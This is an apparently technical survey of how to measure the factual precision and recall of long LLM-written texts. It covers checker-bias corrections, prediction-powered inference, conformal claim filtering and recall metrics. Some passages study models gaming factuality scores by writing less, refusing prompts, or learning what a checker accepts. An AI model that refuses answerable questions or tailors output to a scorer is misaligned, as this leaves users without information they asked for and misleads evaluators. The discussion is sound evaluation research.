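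The automatic checker was 77.0% accurate on the original set, which matches 67 right verdicts out of 87. Accepting every claim would have given 82 right verdicts. Since only five claims were unsupported, the checker can have wrongly accepted at most five, so at least 15 of its 20 mistakes were wrong rejections. Its sensitivity, the share of supported claims it accepted, was therefore between 76% and 82%. On these figures, its specificity, the share of unsupported claims it rejected, could be anything from 0% to 100%.

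Even if Han and colleagues had published every verdict, five false claims would be too few to estimate the checker's specificity precisely. If the checker rejected four of the five, its estimated specificity would be 80%, with an exact 95% interval from 28% to 99%. With a sensitivity of 0.95, a raw score of 91.25% could then correspond to a precision anywhere from 84% to 96%, and a raw score of 65% to anything from 0% to 68%. Uncertainty about specificity matters most for texts with low precision, because they contain the most false claims that the checker could accept.

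Han and colleagues therefore made false claims by negating supported ones or changing their numbers, and had people confirm that the results were false. The checker was 88.5% accurate on this set. But a changed number contradicts its source, whereas a real unsupported claim often just goes further than its source. Specificity measured on planted errors may therefore overestimate specificity on real ones.

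It is also possible to find more real errors by looking where the checker has already rejected claims. With a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.80 and a precision of 95%, the checker rejects 8.75% of claims, and 46% of those are unsupported. A person who labels 50 rejected claims will find about 23 false ones, compared with two or three in a random 50. The evaluator then weights each group by its share of the list. Of the accepted claims, 98.9% are supported, and of the rejected ones, 54.3% are:

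0.9125 × 0.989 + 0.0875 × 0.543 = 95%.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines misattributed numbers in papers written by AI agents, uses this type of design. It takes about 40% of its human-labeled claims from those a strict checker had certified and the rest from those it had not, then reweights the sample.

The correction can be large. Two people audited VeriScore's labels for Amatya and colleagues. On the claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. If these rates applied to the Llama-3.1-8B biographies that scored 35.1% against web evidence, the corrected score would be 0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35, or about 57%. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates come from six versions of the model and two kinds of prompts, and they leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed.

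### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which a 2023 paper of that name introduced, doesn't need the two error rates. People label a small random subset of the claims, and the checker judges all of them. The evaluator then corrects the checker's average by the average gap between the people and the checker:

estimate = (share the checker accepts among the other claims) + (average of human label − checker's verdict in the subset).

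Suppose the checker accepts 91.25% of the claims in a long list, and people label 100 random claims from it. They find 95 supported. The checker accepted 90 of those 95 and one of the other five, or 91 in all. Adding the 4-point difference to 91.25% gives an estimate of 95.25%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, using the same 100 labels, gives 95.3%.

The subset has to be random, or the gap measured in it will not represent the rest of the claims. Labeling it is still expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) estimates that labeling a claim from scratch costs about $7.50, so 100 labels would cost about $750.

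Because the correction comes from human labels, a bad checker doesn't bias the estimate. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out that it makes the interval wider but not invalid. It can also make PPI worse than human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, prevents this in large samples by giving the checker's verdicts an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human average in the subset + λ × (checker's average on the rest − checker's average in the subset).

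Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 removes the checker's influence. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. For the checker above, the best λ is about 0.45 on the model with 95% precision and 0.79 on the one with 60%.

The table shows margins of error in points for 95% intervals, calculated from the large-sample formulas. The calculations assume 100 randomly chosen claims labeled by humans and an unlimited number of claims that only the checker judges.

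| Method | Precision 95% | Precision 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| PPI | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| PPI++ | 3.5 | 6.1 |

On the weaker model, 100 labels with PPI++ are as informative as about 246 without it. On the accurate model, they are only as informative as about 150, because nearly all of its claims are supported and more than half of the checker's rejections are wrong.

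Martinon and colleagues measure the gain the same way. In their simulations, 500 human labels and 1,000 automatic ones were worth about 1,100 human labels when the two correlated at 0.9, and about 500 when they correlated at 0.1. The correlation in the example above is 0.58 at a precision of 95% and 0.77 at 60%.

These formulas also need enough labels. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 for intervals based on a normal distribution, and a resampling method below that. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 and cites a finding that PPI sometimes does worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. The problem is worse when errors are rare. With 100 labels and a precision of 95%, the sample contains about five false claims, so the margins in the table are too narrow. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses model predictions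 to choose what people label, reports that its intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events.

The table also assumes independent claims. If the 100 labels come from a handful of responses, the margins should be wider for every method.

### Coverage and interval widths

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples ordinary PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ and the method that weights accepted and rejected claims separately both have the lowest variance possible.

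They then simulated judges with sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8, each on 2,000 items of which people had labeled 1% to 10%. All the corrected methods gave 90% intervals that contained the true value about 90% of the time, though Rogan–Gladen's coverage was often higher. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

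Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and the methods could use only a random 10% of them as human labels. Two OpenAI models acted as judges. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | How often the 90% interval contained the true rate | Average width, in points |
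|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the pair and judge | not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 27 to 30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 76 points wide is almost useless. Even PPI++ did no better than the 41 to 49 human labels alone, which by the usual formula would have given intervals 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were too weak to help, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46.

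Lee and colleagues got much better results from Rogan–Gladen on other Chatbot Arena votes. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rates 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 points wide. They compared six older models of very different quality, which probably made the judge's job easier, and they may have had more labels. Both studies used votes on which answer was better, so they don't show how wide the intervals would be for factual claims. A good claim checker may be far more accurate than the judges in these studies, but supported claims are also likely to be much more common than wins.

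### Error rates that change between models and topics

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wider intervals because it can reuse old labels. Suppose people labeled claims from the model with 60% precision, and the evaluator wants to score the model with 95% precision. On the old claims the checker was 5 points too generous, so PPI would subtract 5 points from 91.25% and get 86.25%, which is further from the truth than the raw score. Rogan–Gladen would still give 95%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of claims that are supported. Weighting accepted and rejected claims separately also fails, because the share of accepted claims that are supported changes with precision, from 87.7% at 60% precision to 98.9% at 95%.

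This advantage disappears if the checker's error rates depend on which model wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points.

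| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge score | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing labels between the models made the error much larger than the raw score's, because dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch between them. PPI++ ranked the better model first, but its confidence interval did not contain the true difference between their scores.

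Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate *J* separately for each model and share labels only if the values are close. This check is necessary but not sufficient. On math questions, the data were consistent with no difference in *J*, and Gemma's true lead was only 0.3 points, yet Rogan–Gladen with shared labels put Gemma clearly behind with both judges. Checking *J* also requires labels for each model, so sharing saves less labeling.

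A small difference in the checker's error rates from one model to another can make equally accurate models score differently. Suppose two models both have a precision of 90%, and the checker's specificity is 0.80 for both. If its sensitivity is 0.95 for one and 0.90 for the other, they will score 87.5% and 83%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long known about this problem, and that the bias in a comparison depends on the difference between the two groups' net errors, not on the checker's overall accuracy.

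Topics can have the same effect. SAFE, for example, makes opposite errors on general answers and research reports. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that lets a judge's error rates differ between parts of the test, and some versions of PPI correct each part separately. Both approaches require evaluators to know which parts differ. Separate corrections also need human labels in every part, and Martinon and colleagues apply their minimum of 50 to each.

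### Wrong human labels and faulty claim lists

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. If annotators make mistakes, the misclassification formula applies to them too. For example, if they wrongly reject 5% of supported claims and wrongly accept 5% of unsupported ones, their labels would give a model with a true precision of 95% an average score of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. With unlimited labels, PPI would converge to 90.5%, which is further from 95% than the checker's raw score of 91.25%.

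Human error can be much higher than 5%, as it was for DeepFact's specialists when they worked alone. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that experts were slower and made more mistakes outside their specialty, even when both subjects concerned language models.

High agreement between annotators doesn't rule this out. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two more annotators relabeled 50 claims, and all the labels matched for 94% of them. But the new annotators received the passage that the original label relied on, so they couldn't have noticed that better evidence existed elsewhere.

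The corrections also don't fix errors in the claim list. If the splitter has listed opinions that nobody can support, the annotators will reject them as the checker does, and the corrected score will still be too low. Annotators can flag such entries, but they don't see claims that the splitter left out. To estimate how many are missing, someone has to compare a sample of passages from the original text with the list.

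## Removing doubtful claims to guarantee the rest

A corrected score still leaves the errors in the text. If an evaluator establishes that the sea-wall report has a precision of 95%, the reader still doesn't know which ten claims to ignore. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete the least reliable claims until the rest is entirely correct with a probability that the user chooses. They use *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's scores into a guarantee by comparing them with labeled examples.

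### Finding the threshold

The method needs calibration texts, which are answers to prompts like those the system will receive later. Someone has to label every claim in them as supported or unsupported. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three test sets.

1. **Score each claim.** A higher score should mean that the claim is more likely to be true. In the most successful version, GPT-4 answers the same prompt five more times. A claim gains a point for each new answer that supports it and loses a point for each one that contradicts it.
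2. **Find each text's own threshold.** This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Deleting every claim with that score or a lower one removes all the false claims, and usually some true ones.
3. **Choose one threshold for all texts.** Let *n* be the number of calibration texts and α the failure rate that the user will tolerate. Sort the *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
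4. **Filter new texts.** Split each new text into claims, score them, delete those at or below the threshold, and have a language model write a text from the rest.

Suppose there are ten calibration texts and claims are scored from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring false claim in each text scores 12, 25, 31, 38, 44, 52, 57, 63, 71 and 88. For an 80% guarantee, α is 0.2, and 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth-lowest score is 71, so the filter keeps only claims that score above 71.

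Suppose the new text is the paragraph about the Harrow Bridge, and its claims about the river, the opening date, the designer, the two lanes and the railway station score 95, 91, 82, 76 and 40. The filter deletes the station claim, the only unsupported one. For a 90% guarantee, the position is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, and the threshold is 88. The filter then also deletes the claims about the designer and the two lanes, although the county history confirms both. For a 95% guarantee, the position rounds up to 11, but there are only ten values, so the filter has to delete everything. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration texts, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

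The method works because the new text also has a highest-scoring false claim. If the text comes from the same source as the other ten, that claim's score is equally likely to land in any of the 11 places when all 11 scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The filter removes all the new text's false claims if the score lands in one of the first nine places, which has a probability of 9/11, or 82%. Without the "+ 1" in the formula, the evaluator would have taken the eighth value, and the probability would have been 8/11, or 73%.

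### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is

P(every claim kept from the new text is supported) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds if the calibration texts and the new text are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If no two texts have the same threshold, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

The confidence interval of 85% to 98%, from a sample of 50 claims, estimates the precision of the sea-wall report before any claims are removed. The conformal guarantee applies to the shortened report, which contains no false claims with a probability of at least 80%, for example. It doesn't limit the number of false claims in the up to 20% of texts that still contain some.

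A sampling interval is valid for any report, however unusual, because the evaluator draws the claims at random. The conformal guarantee holds only if the new report resembles the calibration reports, and it takes more labeling at the start. A 95% guarantee for reports of 200 claims would need 19 reports and 3,800 labels, or about 317 hours at five minutes per label. After that, the filter can process new reports without human labels.

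The probability is an average over prompts and possible calibration sets. An evaluator normally has only one calibration set, which may be too easy by chance. With ten calibration texts and an 80% target, the filter has about a 15% chance of making fewer than 70% of later texts fully correct. With 50 texts, the chance is about 4%.

The guarantee can fail if the new texts differ from the calibration texts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated filters on GPT-4's answers and applied them to answers by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of fully correct texts sometimes fell below the target, especially at strict targets and on math problems. In another test, they replaced some true claims in new texts with plausible false ones, and the share fell sharply. Putting enough false claims into the calibration texts restored the share,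 but the filter then returned many more empty texts.

An empty text satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how often the filter leaves at least one claim, and how often the non-empty texts are fully correct. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random. The quality of the scores affects only how many true claims the filter deletes along with the false ones.

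The meaning of "supported" depends on how the claims were labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and counted subjective statements as supported, so their filtered texts can contain opinions. Some later studies use a language model to label the claims, so the guarantee is only that this model would label all the remaining claims as supported.

Missing a false statement when splitting the text does less harm here than in a precision score, because the final text contains only listed claims, so the reader never sees the statement. But the guarantee assumes that the model writing the final text neither adds nor drops anything. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing readers the kept claims next to the text so that they can check this.

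### How much of the text survives

Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were fully correct before filtering. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. About three quarters of the answers to math problems and to questions that people had typed into Google were already correct. The filter raised that share by about 15 points and deleted about a quarter of the claims from the answers to the Google questions and a tenth from the math answers.

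Filtering mainly removes specific details. The filtered biography of the journalist Michael Valpy still says that he worked for The Globe and Mail and wrote several books, but no longer gives his date of birth. Filtering removed the entire biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, and the model instead wrote that it was uncertain and recommended a search engine.

Other studies kept far fewer claims with the same method. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied it to medical answers and to another set of biographies. The paper compared it with a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues and with its own method, MACI, which the next part explains. The table shows the percentage of claims each method kept.

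| Target | Single threshold, medical | Cherian and colleagues, medical | MACI, medical | Single threshold, biographies | Cherian and colleagues, biographies | MACI, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 56 | 71 | 2 | 19 | 43 |
| 90% | 2 | 31 | 50 | 1 | 11 | 25 |
| 95% | 1 | 18 | 30 | 1 | 6 | 13 |

With a single threshold, the filter kept 2% of the claims in these biographies, compared with about half in the original study. The two studies used different texts and labels, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. The original result is a poor guide to what share of claims the filter will keep in other texts.

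Any all-or-nothing standard is harder for a long report to meet. Even if each kept claim had a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others, a filtered report of 200 claims would be entirely correct only 82% of the time.

Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a weaker guarantee, in which at least a chosen share of the kept claims, such as 70%, must be correct. This is close to a guarantee about precision, for example that the remaining text has a precision of at least 70% with 80% probability. The filter deleted fewer claims in this version, but they describe the gain as small. Later work still uses the strict rule. For example, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) requires every kept claim to be supported, with targets of 90% and 95%.

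### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

A single threshold can meet its target on average but miss it on particular subjects. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, tested this on eight topics, with 300 long answers per topic from each model. When the target was for 80% of answers to be fully correct, filtering with a single threshold left 86% of Mistral 7B's answers about inventions fully correct, but only 73% of those about landmarks. For Gemma 3 12B, the share ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies.

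Their method uses part of the calibration data to train a small program that predicts the right threshold for a prompt from its wording. They divide every claim's score by this prediction and choose a single threshold for the adjusted scores, using calibration texts that the program hasn't seen. If the program predicts badly, the average guarantee still holds and only the balance between topics suffers. With this method, every topic came out between 78% and 82% for both models.

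The adaptive threshold distributes the deletions more fairly but doesn't reduce them. Both methods deleted about four in five of the correct claims and left roughly four or five claims per answer. GPT-4o had labeled the claims, and when the researchers compared 40 of its labels with human ones, most disagreements were over correct claims that GPT-4o had rejected. Such mistakes make a filter delete more than it needs to.

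MACI kept more text than the other methods in the table because it also changes how claims are filtered. It combines three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true, sorts the claims from most to least probable, and computes a running product of the probabilities. If the first four probabilities are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83, so a threshold of 0.90 would keep three claims. MACI sometimes randomly keeps the next claim too, so that it doesn't delete more than the target requires. The ordinary method sets a text's threshold by its highest-scoring false claim, so one badly scored claim can have a large effect on the threshold.

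MACI also calibrates a separate threshold for each group of prompts. On the medical answers most likely to contain false claims, a single threshold with an 80% target left only 73% of answers fully correct, while MACI reached 80%. Noh and colleagues found that combining several models' estimates raised the share of claims kept, so part of the gain comes from better scores rather than the new rule. MACI still deletes most of the text at strict targets. With a 95% target, it kept only 10% of the claims on questions written by experts.

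Grouping doesn't protect against new kinds of prompts. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI mostly on easy medical questions and tested it mostly on hard ones. The target was for 80% of answers to be fully correct, but the share fell to 65–77%, depending on the group. Resampling the calibration texts to resemble the new ones raised the range to 75–84%, but this requires knowing what the new prompts look like.

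### Keeping a claim only with the claims it rests on

Deleting claims one by one can leave an argument with a step missing. In one math answer, the ordinary filter deleted the second of two expressions for the slope of a line but kept the next step, which set the two expressions equal. Each remaining step was true, but a reader couldn't follow the solution.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore sets a stricter standard. A text is *coherently factual* if a reader can deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question, and accepted knowledge. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues have GPT-4o draw a graph of the answer, with an arrow from each claim to every claim that relies on it. The filter keeps a claim only if that claim and every claim it relies on, directly or indirectly, pass the threshold. In the sea-wall report, deleting the cost estimate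 would also delete the recommendation that depends on it.

Calibration works much as before. For each labeled answer, the researchers gradually relax the threshold until the remaining text first contains a false or unsupported step. They then take the adjusted quantile of these thresholds. The guarantee holds even if the graphs are wrong, provided people judge the shortened texts directly. The researchers also tried a less laborious labeling method that assumes the graphs are correct, and on math problems it still met the targets when they checked the results by hand.

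On these problems, the method made 90% of the answers coherently factual and kept close to 80% of the claims. These results are much better than those for biographies, but the task was easier, since GPT-4 made errors in only 28% of its original answers. Among the filtered answers without errors, 64% still contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

Coherent fragments were also more useful as a starting point. The researchers gave GPT the question again with the filtered answer and asked it to complete the solution. With a 90% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 11% with the coherent filter and to 17% with the ordinary one. In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) check each step as the model writes and have it replace any step that fails. Their paper gives two different scores for the GPT-4 baseline.

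The graphs limit where the method can work. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten graphs from each of two models and found all ten of GPT-4o's adequate, but only four of Llama 3.1 70B's. GPT-4o struggled with longer answers that contained many claims. The graphs for biographies made no sense and contained loops, because most facts about a person's life don't follow from one another. A research report probably contains both background facts that stand alone and a recommendation that rests on a chain of other claims.

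## What precision leaves out: missing facts and unequal importance

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deletes true claims along with false ones, but precision doesn't measure this loss because it depends only on the claims that remain.

A text can have the same defect without any filtering. Min and colleagues give the example of a model-written biography of Mary I of England. The model wrote that she was queen from July 1553, that she lost her place in the line of succession after her father, Henry VIII, annulled his marriage to her mother, and that her half-brother Edward VI succeeded their father. The biography ends there, without explaining how she became queen after being excluded.

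Someone who checked every claim in this biography would find almost nothing wrong. Checking more claims narrows the margin of error, and a better checker reduces the bias, but both improvements apply only to statements that the text contains. (Claims that the splitter misses are a separate problem, because those are at least in the text.)

### Writing less raises precision

Huang and Chen (2024) point out in *FACTALIGN* that a model could get very high precision by writing only the statement it is most confident about. A model can also raise its FActScore by refusing difficult prompts.

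Two models with the same precision can therefore differ greatly in how much information their texts contain. Min and colleagues automatically scored biographies written by 12 models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, and two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Alpaca 7B, both had precision of about 40%.

| Model | Prompts answered | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 |
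| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0% | 45.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 100% | 17.4 |

Vicuna and Alpaca both had 40% precision, but Vicuna produced about 17 supported claims per prompt to Alpaca's seven, even though it refused some prompts. It also produced about 25 unsupported claims per prompt, compared with Alpaca's ten. Precision doesn't help a reader choose between them, because the choice depends on whether the reader minds errors more than missing facts. The number of claims doesn't measure completeness either. The human-written biographies in the same comparison had the highest precision but averaged only 29 claims.

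Whether a refusal is a fault depends on the question. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) require a test's score to account for refusals. One of their tests uses short questions based on Wikipedia, which they assume was in the models' training data, so a good model should answer all of them. Another uses questions about things that don't exist, which a good model should refuse to answer. They note that refusing prevents false statements but doesn't add to the model's knowledge.

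### F1@K: a target number of claims

Wei and colleagues, who published SAFE and LongFact, tried to remove the incentive to write less. Their score, F1@K, combines precision with a target number of supported claims, *K*. If a text has *n* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

*P* = *S*/*n*,  *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1),  F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose a short answer has ten claims, all supported, and a long answer has 50 claims, 40 of them supported. The short answer scores higher, 100% against 80%, even though the long answer has four times as many supported claims.

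| Answer | Precision | F1 with *K* = 10 | F1 with *K* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Long | 80% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

The short answer scores higher if the target, *K*, is ten claims, and much lower if it is 40. The ranking reverses between 12 and 13, so the evaluator's choice of *K* determines which answer ranks higher.

There is no agreed way to choose *K*, the target number of claims. According to Jafari and colleagues, Wei and colleagues used the median number of claims that a group of models produced. If all the models write too little, this target will be too low. Huang and Chen set *K* at 100 and told the models to give as many details and examples as possible, which suits a test of knowledge but not most questions that people ask.

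F1@K also encourages guessing. While *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*n* + *K*), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model scoring 60% would therefore gain by adding a claim that is only 35% likely to be true. Once *S* reaches *K*, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim in the text.

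The formula that Huang and Chen print is even more lenient, because its recall term counts all claims, including unsupported ones. With a target of 100 claims, an answer with 50 supported claims and no others scores 66.7%. Adding 50 unsupported claims leaves the score at 66.7% under their formula, but lowers it to 50% if recall counts only supported claims.

Trivial claims count toward the target too, as in the Harrow Bridge example. If *K* is 100, the sea-wall report scores 97.4% whether or not it mentions the insurer's refusal to cover the wall. A filter such as Core would remove the least informative claims, but it wouldn't reveal what was missing. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) also object in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that the score doesn't identify the missing facts, and add that it can be hard to find a suitable *K*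 for a given use.

### Training models for factuality

Developers also use these scores to train models, so the incentives matter more. In 2024, Huang and Chen trained small open models on their own responses, which a checker had scored against Wikipedia. They treated a response as a good example if its F1@100 was above 0.75, and a sentence as a good example if the checker accepted all its claims. The rule for sentences favors short, safe statements, but the rule for responses counters this because a response needs more than 60 claims to pass, even if all of them are true. Huang and Chen report that the trained models gave more information without losing precision.

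Training a model to refuse when it is unsure has a very different effect. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared several kinds of training on five tests of long answers. The table shows the average F1@K in percent, measured with VeriScore. "Rewarding VeriScore" means reinforcement learning that gives the model higher rewards for answers with higher factuality scores.

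| Model | Before training | Training to refuse | Rewarding VeriScore | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

A refusal contains no supported claims, so it scores zero here. If Qwen3-8B's remaining answers were as good as before, its drop in score from 65.6 to 30.2 means it refused about 54% of the prompts. Amatya and colleagues saw the same pattern on short questions.

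Luo and colleagues' method lets the model keep the parts of an answer in which it has high confidence. They use VeriScore to label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or toning down content from unreliable steps. They train the model on the labeled reasoning and the rewritten answers. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

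The rewriting isn't supposed to add anything, and by GPT-5's own check, 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing new. A fact missing from the original answer therefore usually stays missing from the training example. The gain in F1@K comes from removing weak claims without losing too many good ones, not from adding missing facts. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because VeriScore both supplied the training labels and scored the results. A model that had only learned which claims VeriScore marks as supported would also score higher.

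### Comparing a text with background documents

Measuring recall properly requires a list of expected facts. Dejl and colleagues take the list from a set of background documents, which they assume contain everything important about the question. Their score is the number of relevant facts that the response covers, divided by the number of relevant facts in the documents. They tried three ways of computing it:

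- In the entailment method, a model splits the response and the documents into claims and discards the document claims that are irrelevant to the question. It then tests which claims follow from which others. A fact is covered if it follows from something in the response.
- In the question method, a model writes questions about the contents of all the texts, answers each one from the response and from the documents, and compares the answers.
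- In the end-to-end method, a model receives the question, the documents and the response in one prompt and lists the covered and missing facts.

The entailment method takes a lot of computation. With 20 claims in the response and 60 in the documents, the model has to make 5,940 comparisons. The method also did worst with all five models that ran it, probably because it compared claims without their context.

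Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets of documents that contradict each other, with responses known to reflect only some of the documents. The labels show whether a method's recall score is plausible, but not exactly what it should be. The best end-to-end version, which used Llama 4, was consistent with the labels 85% of the time, and the best question version 81%. The end-to-end method depended more on the underlying model, and on long documents it sometimes missed that two differently worded statements meant the same thing.

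The researchers also checked 50 outputs of each method by hand. The lists of covered and missing facts were entirely correct in 88% of cases for the end-to-end method, 66% for the question method and 48% for the entailment method. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for the best result runs from 76% to 95%.

They then had five open models answer 500 questions from a Reddit forum, using three documents they had found with Google for each question. The most complete model, gpt-oss-120b, covered 83% of the facts by the end-to-end method and 71% by the question method. Dejl and colleagues think the question method gave a lower score because its list of facts was finer and longer. Recall, like precision, depends on how someone splits the text.

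The score also depends on the documents. A response loses no credit for omitting a fact that all three leave out, but it does lose credit for omitting a false statement that one of them contains. In the Reddit test, a model had summarized the documents before the list was made, so the list may lack some facts from the originals.

### Matching facts that use different words

Even with a good reference list, it can be hard to tell whether a text covers a fact. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about influential European film directors. The reference list includes Federico Fellini, but the answer credits *Eight and a Half* to "Il Maestro", so a search for Fellini's name would wrongly count him as missing. A search for Jean-Luc Godard's name would wrongly count him as covered, because the answer mentions him only as an influence on another director.

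Several claims in a text can also cover a fact together. Checking every combination is impractical, since 35 claims can be combined in about 34 billion ways. LongRecall therefore narrows the search. For each reference fact, it picks the claims with the most similar wording and asks a model whether any of them, alone or together, imply the fact. If not, it picks claims with a similar meaning and asks again. If neither set implies the fact, LongRecall counts it as missing. Ardestani and colleagues report that this method is substantially more accurate than matching words or giving a model both texts in one long prompt.

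Dejl and colleagues got good results from a single prompt, while Ardestani and colleagues say that long prompts fail as the texts get longer. The two findings are compatible, because the end-to-end method also had trouble with long documents.

LongRecall has to be given a list of expected facts. In its tests, some lists came from QAMPARI, a dataset whose questions have about 13 answers each, drawn semi-automatically from Wikipedia's tables and a database of facts. If a table omits a director, an answer gets no credit for naming him. Other lists came from ExpertQA, where experts had judged the claims in existing answers to questions from 32 fields. Ardestani and colleagues kept the claims the experts considered relevant and probably correct. This removes errors, but the list still lacks any important fact that the original answer left out.

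### Ranking the expected facts

Jafari and colleagues, who extract their lists from retrieved documents, also rank the facts by importance. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for how central it is to the subject. The weight is

weight = (relevance − 1)/4 + (centrality − 1)/4,

so a fact rated 5 on both scales has a weight of 2, a fact rated 3 on both has a weight of 1, and a fact rated 1 on both doesn't count. Weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of the list.

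The paragraph covered three of the eight facts on the Harrow Bridge list: the opening date, the river and the designer. The facts could be weighted 2 for the flood; 1.5 each for the opening date, the river and the closure; 1 each for the designer, the new deck and the monument listing; and 0.5 for the end of tolls, for a total of 10. The paragraph's weighted recall would then be 4/10, or 40%. If it had mentioned the flood instead of the designer, its weighted recall would be 50%, but its plain recall would still be 37.5%.

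Jafari and colleagues scored six models on biographies, on LongFact and on the varied prompts of LongForm. They conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. Their table supports this for biographies, where recall was 3% to 11%, and for LongForm, where recall was 4% to 9% and precision was at least 20%. On LongFact, however, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

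Writing more raised recall a little. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the expected facts, with 28.6% precision. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 38 claims and covered 42.6%, with 38.6% precision. The models had higher recall on the few most important facts than on the full list of expected facts.

The recall figures for biographies are suspiciously low. The models wrote roughly 28 to 38 claims about each person but covered, on average, at most about one of the 11 expected facts. One cause may be the prompt for generating the lists of expected facts, which instructs the model to choose facts that offer new insights or something unusual and to avoid general statements. A person's profession may therefore be left out. The prompt for checking coverage is also strict, counting a fact only if the text states or implies it. A biography that mentions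 an award nomination but not the category would fail on a fact that includes both. The low scores may partly reflect these prompts, and they are weak evidence that models leave out nine tenths of what matters.

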